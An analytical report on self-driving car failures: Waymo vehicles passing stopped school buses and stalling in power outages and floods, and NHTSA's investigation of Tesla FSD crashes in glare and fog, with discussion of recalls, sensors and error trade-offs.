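Buses from several manufacturers would help Waymo check whether the car recognises different lights and stop arms. They would help less with a fault in predicting what moving traffic is about to do. Waymo may therefore have suspected a perception problem as well, though it hasn't said so. The data could affect cars on the road only after Waymo had used it in training or testing and sent out another release, so the violations that followed don't show that it was worthless.

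### A wrong answer from a remote agent

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane to the Waymo's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo and the vehicle behind it then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, without a crash. The NTSB describes only the Waymo as driverless.

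There is no evidence in this account that the priority features were at fault. The car may have applied the new order of priorities as Waymo intended. That order keeps the car in place while the signals are active, but it failed here because the human agent had just wrongly told the car that they weren't.

The car's own perception may also have been at fault. The software requested an agent's help even in daylight, in clear weather and on a dry road. Waymo has said that its cars don't rely on an agent's advice alone. Either the software hadn't recognised the extended stop arms with enough confidence to reject the agent's answer, or it had and followed the answer anyway. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't establish which of these happened or describe what the agent could see on the screen.

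Waymo could keep the car stopped whenever an agent answers "yes", and release it after a "no" only if the car's own cameras also found no active signals. Cars would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind parked buses, but an agent's mistake could no longer send a car past a stop arm that its cameras had detected.

NHTSA had already told Waymo on December 3, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe in detail the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, and to give the criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the answers were due on January 20, eight days after the incident on East Oltorf Street.

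The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman writes that the agency's final report will probably take 12 to 24 months.

### The district's request to stop at school hours

In its November letter, the Austin district had demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. This would have narrowed the operational design domain by time of day. Its great advantage over a software fix was that it didn't depend on finding the cause. It would have prevented both the violations from the prediction defect and the one on January 12. Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours.

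The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told CNN that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating," as quoted by Wilkins in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its cars had "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle," and told NHTSA that the sensors and software for detecting people and avoiding collisions had kept working throughout.

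The district's strongest counterexample was a recording of a car passing a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Both descriptions can be true if the student had already left the car's lane. But the law requires drivers to wait because children near a bus may turn back or run out from behind it, so an empty path when the car moves off is only weak evidence that passing is safe. The absence of any collision is better evidence for Waymo, though a few dozen incidents is a small sample for judging a rare outcome.

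Four days after the district's letter, Tanya Topka, who directs the NHTSA office that investigates defects, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those hours, had a fix, and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On December 2, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall. Waymo mentioned neither the letter nor the email in the chronology it filed, so how much they influenced the decision is unknown.

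### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and closed its evaluation from the previous year. The query covers nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. In the filing, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" of those it identified happened after November 17, 2025. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

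Press coverage makes the timing of the incidents easy to misread. Claims Journal, for instance, reports that most incidents came after the fix and, a few paragraphs later, mentions 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Those 25 all happened by November 14, 2025. If NHTSA counted all 25, at least 26 more would have had to happen after November 17 to make up a majority. Austin had recorded only five more by mid-January.

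NHTSA may well know of incidents that no school district has made public. Its December request covered every case Waymo knew of, under a broad definition that included passing a bus whose stop arm was only starting to extend. But the filing lists only eight Austin citations, and the manufacturer's count and the total are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large the majority is or which incidents belong to it.

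The cars could have improved even if most of the incidents came after the fix, because the period after it was much longer. About nine weeks passed between the wide release in mid-September and the end of the rollout, and almost a year between then and the query. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the first period and 20 in the second. Two thirds would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. If the fleet also grew, the rate per car would have fallen further. But even a much lower rate would mean that the update had not stopped the cars from passing school buses.

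Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Citations are an incomplete measure because they depend on a camera or a police officer catching the car, and schools were closed for much of the summer. Still, if Austin's cameras kept running and Waymo kept operating there on the same scale, the claim is fairly strong evidence of improvement. At the previous winter's rate of nearly one citation per school week, Waymo would have received almost 20 in Austin alone during the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the start of the query.

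In that case, something Waymo did after November 2025 probably helped more than the recall remedy had. It could have been better perception, retrained prediction or new instructions for the agents. Waymo didn't identify the change in its short statement.

A recall query may end with no further action or lead to a new or wider recall, so opening one does not establish that a remedy failed. The later incidents may also have had different causes. NHTSA could conclude that Waymo fully repaired the defect it described in 2025 and that the cars passed buses afterwards for other reasons, as seems to have happened on January 12. In that case, the recall would have been too narrow, even though the update worked as Waymo said it would.

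The query was still open on November 20, when Waymo announced two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on the remedy and had halted its freeway service across the United States. The other concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic. It followed a collision in which the car had obeyed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. As with the school buses, the car first responded correctly to a signal and then failed to handle what came next. Waymo completed the update for this recall on November 6, the day NHTSA opened the school-bus query.

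### Whether the cars do better than human drivers

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he believed the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). Peña also cited Waymo's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians, but that rate doesn't show whether its cars handle stopped school buses better than human drivers do, because a driver can pass many stopped buses illegally without hitting anyone.

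Testing the claim would require the rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus, both for Waymo's cars and for human drivers in the same places. An encounter should count only if the driver had a chance to pass. Drivers waiting behind another stopped car can't pass illegally, so counting them would make human drivers look better than they are.

Waymo should be able to calculate its own passing rate from its cars' recordings. In December 2025, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a count needed to calculate that rate. The rate for human drivers is harder to get because bus cameras are meant to catch drivers who pass, and someone would also have to count those who stop. Waymo's Safety Board looked at information on human passing rates before it decided on the recall, but neither the recall filing nor Peña's statement gives a rate for people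 or for Waymo's cars.

Austin's school district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, or about 195 a week over a 36-week school year. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo accounted for about 1.5 a week, or roughly 0.8%. Even before the fix, its cars were doing better than the average driver if they made up more than 0.8% of encounters with stopped buses, and worse if they made up less. At the winter rate of nearly one pass per school week, that threshold falls to about 0.5%. No published figure gives Waymo's share of encounters, which depends on how many cars it has and on where and when they drive.

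Peña also made the claim early, less than three weeks after the rollout ended, with Thanksgiving in between. If human drivers illegally pass one bus in every 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with no illegal passes, or about 4,700 with one, to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better. It may have had that many across all its cities, or it may have relied on simulation, but nobody outside the company can check without knowing the number of encounters.

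Averages also don't show how differently people and fleets respond to a ticket. Austin used to record 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year, and Hafezizadeh attributes the decline since then to fewer repeat offenders. A human driver who gets a ticket can decide to be more careful the next day. Waymo's cars share their software, so a citation in Austin changes nothing until engineers find the cause and send out an update, which can then correct every car at once. It would be unfair to treat the fleet as one driver with two dozen tickets, since no single person meets nearly as many buses. Still, the defect behind the recall took eight weeks to fix, counting from the first known event until the last car had the update, and the cars kept driving past Austin's schools throughout.

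## Dark traffic lights and flooded roads: Waymo in San Francisco and San Antonio

Waymo's cars share software and a pool of remote assistance staff. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a power substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and so many cars requested help at once that some were stopped in the road waiting for a response. Four months later, in San Antonio, Texas, a Waymo drove into floodwater that its software had already detected.

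### A rule that worked 7,000 times

At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Fortune (2025), and the traffic lights at major intersections were dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that the company's cars have a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The car stops, lets earlier arrivals go first, and then crosses. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

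Before crossing, however, a car may ask remote assistance to confirm its choice. Waymo says this happens occasionally but doesn't say what triggers it. One plausible reason is that glare or a bad viewing angle can make a working signal look dark. A car that mistook a red light for a dead one would stop and then drive through the red.

Waymo introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and says they worked during smaller outages. This time the requests arrived in what it calls a "concentrated spike," and a backlog built up. The slow answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. A Mission District resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Videos showed others stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

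A Waymo spokesperson announced a little after 7 p.m. that the company had suspended service, and the fleet was back on the roads on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). Riders therefore went without the service for between 17 and 23 hours. Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

The figure of 7,000 crossings is hard to judge without knowing how many cars got stuck. If one crossing in 100 had involved a ten-minute wait, cars would have blocked an intersection about 70 times. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of agents on duty.

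### How a queue stops a fleet

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 400 cars share 10 agents, close to the one agent per 43 cars that Waymo later reported for its whole fleet. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so the agents can handle 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request every 200 minutes of driving, or two a minute across all 400 cars, so the agents are idle about 90% of the time.

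Now the power fails, and each car sends a request for every 10 minutes of driving. The fleet at first sends 40 requests a minute, twice what the agents can answer, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. The growth slows because waiting cars send no new requests. It stops when 200 cars are waiting and the other 200 are still moving, since the moving cars send exactly 20 requests a minute. About 190 cars are waiting after half an hour.

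Suppose N cars each drive for Z minutes between requests, and the capacity is μ answers a minute. If N/Z is well above μ, the number of stopped cars settles near N − μZ.

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute at the start | Cars standing still | Time until an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 minutes | 2 | 1 | 30 seconds |
| 25 minutes | 16 | About 9 | A little over 30 seconds |
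| 10 minutes | 40 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 80 | 300 | 15 minutes |

When requests come every 10 minutes instead of every 25, there are two and a half times as many requests but more than 20 times as many stopped cars. This may be why the confirmations caused no trouble in smaller outages. As long as the agents had spare capacity, a larger outage would have looked only slightly worse than a small one.

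The example doesn't account for how a stopped car can trap the car behind it, which may then need help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who wrote about the outage for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which Smith thinks may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival could spend time on a car that is still blocked.

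The cars could handle each dark signal on its own, and a test with one car at one dark intersection would probably have found nothing wrong. The change in the environment was that so many signals failed at the same time.

### Fewer questions

Waymo's main change was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo doesn't explain how the software uses this information, but a calculation shows why it could help. Suppose the perception model wrongly reports 1 in 10,000 lit signals as dark, and that on a normal day 1 in 10,000 signals really is dark. Half of all "dark" reports are then mistakes, so it makes sense for the car to ask a person. When a third of the signals are dark, only about 1 report in 5,000 is a mistake. In 7,000 crossings at signals reported dark, one or two of the signals would actually be lit, and the car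 would still stop before crossing.

This is label shift, because dark signals became far more common but looked the same. The perception model doesn't need retraining. The software only needs data showing that the power is out, and can then skip most of the confirmations. Agents also make mistakes, as the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin showed a few weeks later, so fewer confirmations don't necessarily make the cars less safe.

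The change would also help if the cars lost contact with the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block streets after an earthquake or a fire. Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. A bystander can't tell whether a stopped car is waiting for an agent or has lost its connection, but extra agents would help only in the first case. A car that doesn't need to ask can keep moving in either case, provided that it received the outage information before the network failed.

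Treating every dark signal as a four-way stop is also wrong when a police officer is directing traffic, as officers did at some San Francisco intersections that weekend. Knowing about the outage doesn't help a car read an officer's gestures. In November 2026, Waymo was still fixing how its cars handle them.

Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and more coordination with the mayor's office. It described all these changes within days of the outage, while still introducing them, so its account can't show whether they worked.

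### Into the water at reduced speed

Waymo opened its San Antonio service in February 2026, across 60 square miles. In early April, one of its cars became stranded in floodwater near McCullough Avenue, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). On April 20, when the airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain, a flood swept another car into Salado Creek. Both cars were empty. KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reported the next day that Waymo had not yet recovered the second car.

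Waymo described the April 20 event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On a road with a 40-mph limit, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed." Waymo defines the defect as a car on a higher-speed road possibly slowing down for a potentially impassable flooded lane but not stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

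So perception worked at least partly, and the error was in choosing what to do next. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank. This could happen in several ways, the simplest being a planner that slows the car in proportion to how hazardous the road looks. That's a good policy for potholes and puddles, because the harm they do depends mostly on speed. But deep, moving water can carry away a car that enters at walking pace, so slowing down protects it much less than stopping.

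The software may also have lacked a reliable estimate of the water's depth, because cameras and lidar give much better information about the surface of muddy water than about the road underneath. If the software rated a deep flood as unlikely, it may have slowed down as a compromise between driving on and stopping, even though that was the wrong choice for a flood.

The road's speed may have mattered too. A car that stops in 40 mph traffic risks being hit from behind, so engineers have reason to require stronger evidence before the car stops there than on a side street. Waymo described the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, which suggests its cars already stopped for such water on slower ones.

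### Keeping the cars away from floods

On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo called this an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one.

The interim remedy makes a car less likely to encounter a flood, but no better at handling one. Like the school-hours pause that Austin's school district had demanded, it could be put in place before the fault was diagnosed. A repair would require that diagnosis, as well as new software and tests that include deep water.

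Narrowing the domain works only if the company knows in time that conditions are getting worse. During a storm in Atlanta on May 20, an unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour before Waymo recovered it, according to Quartz (2026). All the affected cars had received the interim remedy a month earlier. Waymo said the roads were flooding before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, which are among the signals it uses to prepare its fleet.

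A passenger in Atlanta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her taxi tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church parking lot, and an agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, then jerked and stopped for five to ten minutes. If she is right about the speed, this was a different failure from the one in San Antonio, where the car slowed down. The software may have missed the water. In that case, a recall remedy that only made cars stop for detected floods would not have helped her.

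The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a broken water main. Waymo didn't answer. Weather controls can't keep a car out of that kind of flood, so the car would have to recognise the water and stop on its own.

After the Atlanta incident, Waymo kept its cars away from floods by stopping service throughout Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been suspended since April. According to Traffic Technology Today, Waymo had said only weeks earlier that the recall wouldn't disrupt service in Houston.

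### The car that stopped in Austin

In early May, between the floods in San Antonio and Atlanta, a Waymo in Austin stalled on North Lamar Boulevard because of water on the road. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty, according to Traffic Technology Today.

The interim remedy in the recall filing changed where and when Waymo's cars drove, not how they reacted to water. The filing therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Waymo had made its cars too cautious after San Antonio, and the Austin car may have behaved as it would have in March. It may even have been right to stop, because water can be deeper in one lane than in the next. But if its lane was passable too, it made the opposite mistake from the car in San Antonio.

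Both mistakes can come from the same uncertainty. Let p be the probability that the water ahead is impassable, D the cost of driving into impassable water, and S the cost of stopping for harmless water. On average, stopping is the better choice when

p × D > (1 − p) × S.

If driving into a flood is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability p of a flood is above about 0.2%. At that threshold, the policy could be correct even if nearly all of the car's stops were needless.

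Suppose a fleet meets standing water 10,000 times, and 20 of those stretches are impassable (these numbers are also illustrative). With a cautious setting, the cars stop for all 20 floods and for 2,000 harmless puddles. With a bold setting, they stop for 15 floods and 100 puddles, and drive into the other five floods. If driving into a flood is as bad as 500 needless stops, the cautious setting is better, because its errors add up to 2,000 needless stops and the bold setting's to the equivalent of 2,600. If driving into a flood is only as bad as 100 needless stops, the bold setting's total falls to 600 and it becomes the better choice.

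A software update that changes only the threshold moves the fleet between settings like these, reducing one kind of mistake but increasing the other. To reduce both, the cars have to tell deep water from shallow water more accurately. If better perception let them stop for all 20 floods and only 100 puddles, the total penalty would be 100, whatever the penalty for driving into a flood.

Each driver on North Lamar could see how high the water came on the vehicle ahead, which was some useful evidence. A Waymo could in principle do the same with its cameras and lidar. This evidence has limited value, because people misjudge floods too, and a truck may get through water that would stop a car.

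The harm from a needless stop also depends on where the car stops. An empty car waiting short of a puddle on a quiet street affects almost nobody. A car stopped in the only shallow lane forces everyone else into deeper water or blocks them completely. Stopping in the flood is even worse if the water is rising. The best response is often to turn around early, which requires the software to recognise the flood while there is still room to turn.

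### What a repair would look like

Waymo still had no final remedy for the flood recall when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on May 11 in its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The agency required Waymo to submit an amended report once the company had a remedy. No such report appears to be public.

Waymo did change its software, though, before it brought riders back in San Antonio in September. It adjusted its weather alerts and improved the cars' ability to detect floodwater and change their route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). The cars also drove there for a few weeks without passengers before riders returned. In October Waymo opened the service to everyone in the city, as KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reported.

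The detection update is meant to fix the cars' ability to recognize floodwater, while the alerts help Waymo keep cars out of bad conditions. With both changes in place, an absence of flooding incidents in San Antonio wouldn't show that the cars had learned to handle floods, because they might have stayed in the depot when it rained. To separate the two effects, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars encountered deep water and what they did each time.

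On freeways, Waymo narrowed its operating domain, repaired its software, and then narrowed the domain again. After the June recall over construction zones, it limited the scope of operation while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). By June 29, new software had reached all its driverless vehicles, according to a later version of the filing. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes eight incidents involving Waymo's cars and closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury.

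California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the nationwide halt and the November recall of 4,488 vehicles followed. Rivers compares that recall's interim remedy to the one for floods, since in both cases the company took its cars out of conditions they couldn't handle. The June software may have corrected how the cars drive in some construction zones but not in others.

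### San Francisco again, in the rain

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service because of a flash flood warning five days after the power cut of December 2025, according to Futurism's *Christmas Break*. The storm of November 18, 2026 was a harder test, because Waymo kept some of its cars on the road at first. Downtown San Francisco got 2.31 inches of rain that day, nearly as much as it usually gets in all of November. Waymo had watched the forecast for hours and reduced its fleet beforehand. It stopped the service shortly after 11 a.m., but cars were already stuck.

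The mayor counted at least five Waymo robotaxis stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One had stopped at Oak and Cole Streets in the lane with the least water, blocking the way through. A passenger at another flooded intersection waited through half an hour of failed attempts before remote staff got her car into the right-hand lane.

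Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as apparently unable or unwilling to drive through the water. A car that drove into deep water and broke down would need to stop earlier, as in San Antonio, while one that stopped at water it could have crossed would need to judge depth better, as perhaps in Austin. It is unclear from the reports which happened to each of the five cars, or whether they had the flood-detection update from San Antonio.

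Waymo resumed service the next day, then stopped again at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, this time before the heavy rain began. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The mayor was urging residents to avoid unnecessary travel that week, so the pause probably inconvenienced riders less than it would have on a dry day. It also kept the cars out of the way of emergency crews. In a city with frequent storms, the same policy would make the service much less useful and give Waymo a stronger reason to build a car that can distinguish a puddle from a flood.

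## Tesla's cameras in glare and fog, and objects that resemble signals

Waymo decides whether its cars drive in a storm, whereas Tesla leaves that decision to the owner. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the software fails. FSD relies on cameras alone, while Waymo's cars also carry radar and lidar.

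### Two changes at Tesla

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and switched to an end-to-end model with version 12 in 2024. It wrote in its release notes that the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets and was trained on millions of video clips. Outsiders can't check these claims directly, because Tesla publishes neither the code nor the network. Watching the car doesn't show whether a network has replaced the rules either, because a stop at a red light looks the same in both cases.

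At least one job, detecting when the cameras can't see well, seems to have stayed outside the driving network. When Tesla gave up radar, it added a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to do this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks about two versions of a "vision failsafe," including their training data, cutoff points and false alarms. Those questions suggest a trained classifier with a threshold that someone at Tesla has to choose.

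Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote in September 2026 that the next version of Full Self-Driving, version 15, would predict hazards earlier and react faster, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Teslarati also reports that the new version has a much bigger network. These are company claims about software that most customers didn't have yet.

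### Nine crashes

On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, into four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

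By March 18, 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA closed PE24031 that day and moved the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 vehicles, which is roughly every Tesla in the United States equipped with FSD, whether or not the car is known to be defective. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related.

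In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software failed to detect that ordinary conditions were impairing the cameras, or didn't alert the driver until just before the crash. NHTSA learned of more crashes in similar surroundings from Tesla's answers to the agency. It found that in each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The public documents don't give speeds or warning times for each crash, but we can estimate how early a warning has to come. At 60 mph a car covers about 27 metres a second. If the driver takes two and a half seconds to react and then brakes hard, the car travels about 118 metres before it stops. The alert therefore has to come at least 4.4 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, and an alert one second before impact is too late for a driver who isn't already braking.

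NHTSA changed its description of the suspected defect between the two stages. In 2024 it was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, and in 2026 it was a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The second description sets a lower standard, because the software can meet it without being able to see through fog.

The nine crashes can't show whether the end-to-end model handles poor visibility better than the old code did. The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, before customers had version 12, and NHTSA doesn't give the software version in its public accounts of the others.

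### Tesla's answers

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and started developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which cars. The agency also suspects there were more crashes than it knows of, because Tesla said gaps in its data kept the company from identifying them consistently.

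Another update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, a driver who is looking away from the screen could miss the alert. Tesla may have wanted to spare drivers needless alarms, and NHTSA has asked the company for its reasons and any safety tests.

The agency also wants everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us," which Tesla had handed over earlier, a request that Electrek (2026) singled out. The document isn't public, and its title alone is weak evidence that Tesla's engineers knew radar would have prevented such crashes. NHTSA says only that the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and to changes in the degradation detection.

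Tesla has kept most of its side of the case out of public view. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that its answers would help competitors and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand, and it asked for them to be kept confidential permanently. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), the entire reply to one later set of questions is confidential.

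Tesla's answers to most of the latest questions were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to explain how it had reduced false braking in poor visibility, because Tesla said it needed more time to find its studies of whether those changes worked. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears to have done neither.

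### What happens to the image

A camera pixel can measure light only up to a limit. If the sun shines straight into it, the pixel reaches that limit and records white, and whatever was in front of the sun at that spot is lost from the picture. Glare also degrades the rest of the image, because the windshield and lens scatter sunlight across it.

Suppose a pixel showing a dark car collects 10 photons, and a pixel showing the road beside it collects 20. (Real pixels collect far more.) Random fluctuation is about the square root of the count, so these counts fluctuate by three to five photons, and the difference of 10 stands out. If scattered sunlight adds 200 photons to each pixel, the counts become 210 and 220, and the fluctuation rises to about 15, which hides the difference. Averaging over 100 such pixels reduces the fluctuation to 1.5 and makes the car detectable again. A nearby car, which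 fills many pixels, can therefore remain visible in glare that hides a distant one.

Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates this problem. Presumably the network reads the sensor's raw counts instead of a finished picture, in which counts of 210 and 220 might become the same shade of grey. That could help a good deal, but it can't recover anything from a pixel that is already full, and it doesn't remove the random fluctuation. Tesla's claim is therefore hard to believe without test results, which NHTSA has requested.

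Fog works differently. Droplets scatter light from the car ahead out of the line of sight, and scatter other light into it. Contrast falls with distance d as

C(d) = C(0) × e^(−βd),

where β measures how dense the fog is. If visibility is 100 metres, in the sense that 5% of the contrast remains at that distance, β is about 0.03 per metre. Lidar has to send its pulse through the fog twice, out and back, so the exponent doubles. The table assumes that the fog scatters laser light about as strongly as visible light.

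| Distance | Contrast left for a camera | Share of the lidar pulse that the fog lets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 metres | 47% | 22% |
| 50 metres | 22% | 5% |
| 100 metres | 5% | 0.25% |

The two columns don't show which sensor performs better, since a lidar can detect a very weak echo. But droplets close to the car also send back echoes, and thick fog can blind a lidar too. Glare affects a lidar much less, because it supplies its own light and can filter out most other colors.

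Radar has the clearest advantage in fog. Car radar uses waves about four millimetres long, a couple of hundred times the size of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. They also pass through most airborne dust, which dims a camera image much as fog does but can appear within a second when a truck ahead runs onto a dirt shoulder. Radar also measures distance and closing speed directly. But it captures shape only coarsely and doesn't capture color, so it could detect the vehicle ahead but not whether the traffic light is red.

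In fog this thick, even a perfect alert would come too late at 60 mph, because the driver needs 118 metres and nobody can see that far. The car has to slow down beforehand, whatever sensors it has.

### The argument over radar

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that radar and lidar make a car less safe because the software may rely on the wrong sensor when they disagree. He has also long argued that cameras and a neural network should be enough, since people drive with two eyes and a brain.

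Radar can disagree with cameras because the radar is wrong. An echo from an overhead sign can look like a stopped car, and a car that brakes hard for it may get hit from behind. Uber's engineers were worried enough about false alarms to delay emergency braking by one second in Tempe. But disagreement can also reveal an error. If the radar reports a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the cameras report an empty road, the car can slow down before it has determined what is wrong. A camera-only car has to detect from the image alone that something is missing, and the nine crashes suggest that Tesla's software has done this badly.

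If the cameras and the radar each miss the vehicle ahead in one out of 10 glare scenes, and their misses are independent, both miss it in one out of 100. But a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports a vehicle also brakes for the false alarms of both. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by giving radar more weight only when visibility is poor.

The comparison with human eyes is weaker than it seems, because people also crash in fog and glare, and careful drivers lower the sun visor, squint and slow down. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, which quotes Musk's case for cameras, counters that such conditions affect lidar little. That is fair for glare, but thick fog affects lidar more than the article suggests.

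Tesla's best evidence is its overall crash record. Teslarati reports that, by Tesla's own figures, cars with FSD engaged drove 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. But these figures measure the software together with a supervising driver, and they don't separate fog from clear weather. If owners switch FSD off when they see fog, the foggy miles count as manual driving, which makes FSD look safer by comparison.

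### The moon and the billboard

In July 2021, a Tesla owner posted a video of his car mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. The moon was low and yellow over the road, and the car's display repeatedly showed yellow lights. He wrote that the car kept trying to slow down.

The cameras captured the moon clearly, but the software mistook it for a traffic light, even though the video contained enough information to tell the two apart. The full moon looks as large as a standard 30-centimetre traffic light lens at about 34 metres. A car travelling at 60 mph would pass a real light at that distance in less than a second and a half, and the light would grow and rise in the picture as the car approached, whereas the moon stays the same size in the same place for miles. A model that compares frames over a few seconds can learn this difference, and engineers could also write a rule for it. Lidar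 would have helped too, since it would have detected nothing 34 metres ahead.

Melanie Mitchell discussed the other case in *Science* in 2023, in which a car treated a stop sign pictured on a billboard as a real one. This error is harder to fix because a real stop sign is also a flat panel with a red octagon on it. Motion and lidar therefore don't distinguish the two as clearly, though the picture may be the wrong size or too high up. A person understands that a stop sign in an advertisement isn't meant to direct traffic.

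Carmakers such as Tesla could add billboards that show stop signs to the training data. This would probably prevent most mistakes with billboards, but it might not help with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt or on the back of a van. Engineers could instead write a rule that the car stops only for signs on its map. That would handle both the billboard and the T-shirt, but the car would then ignore a stop sign held by a road worker and the stop arm of a school bus. Mitchell thinks people avoid such mistakes because they understand the situation.

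These remedies would not help with glare. Retraining can help a network recognise a washed-out image and make better use of it, but it can't restore what the camera failed to capture. Conversely, radar would not have helped with the billboard.

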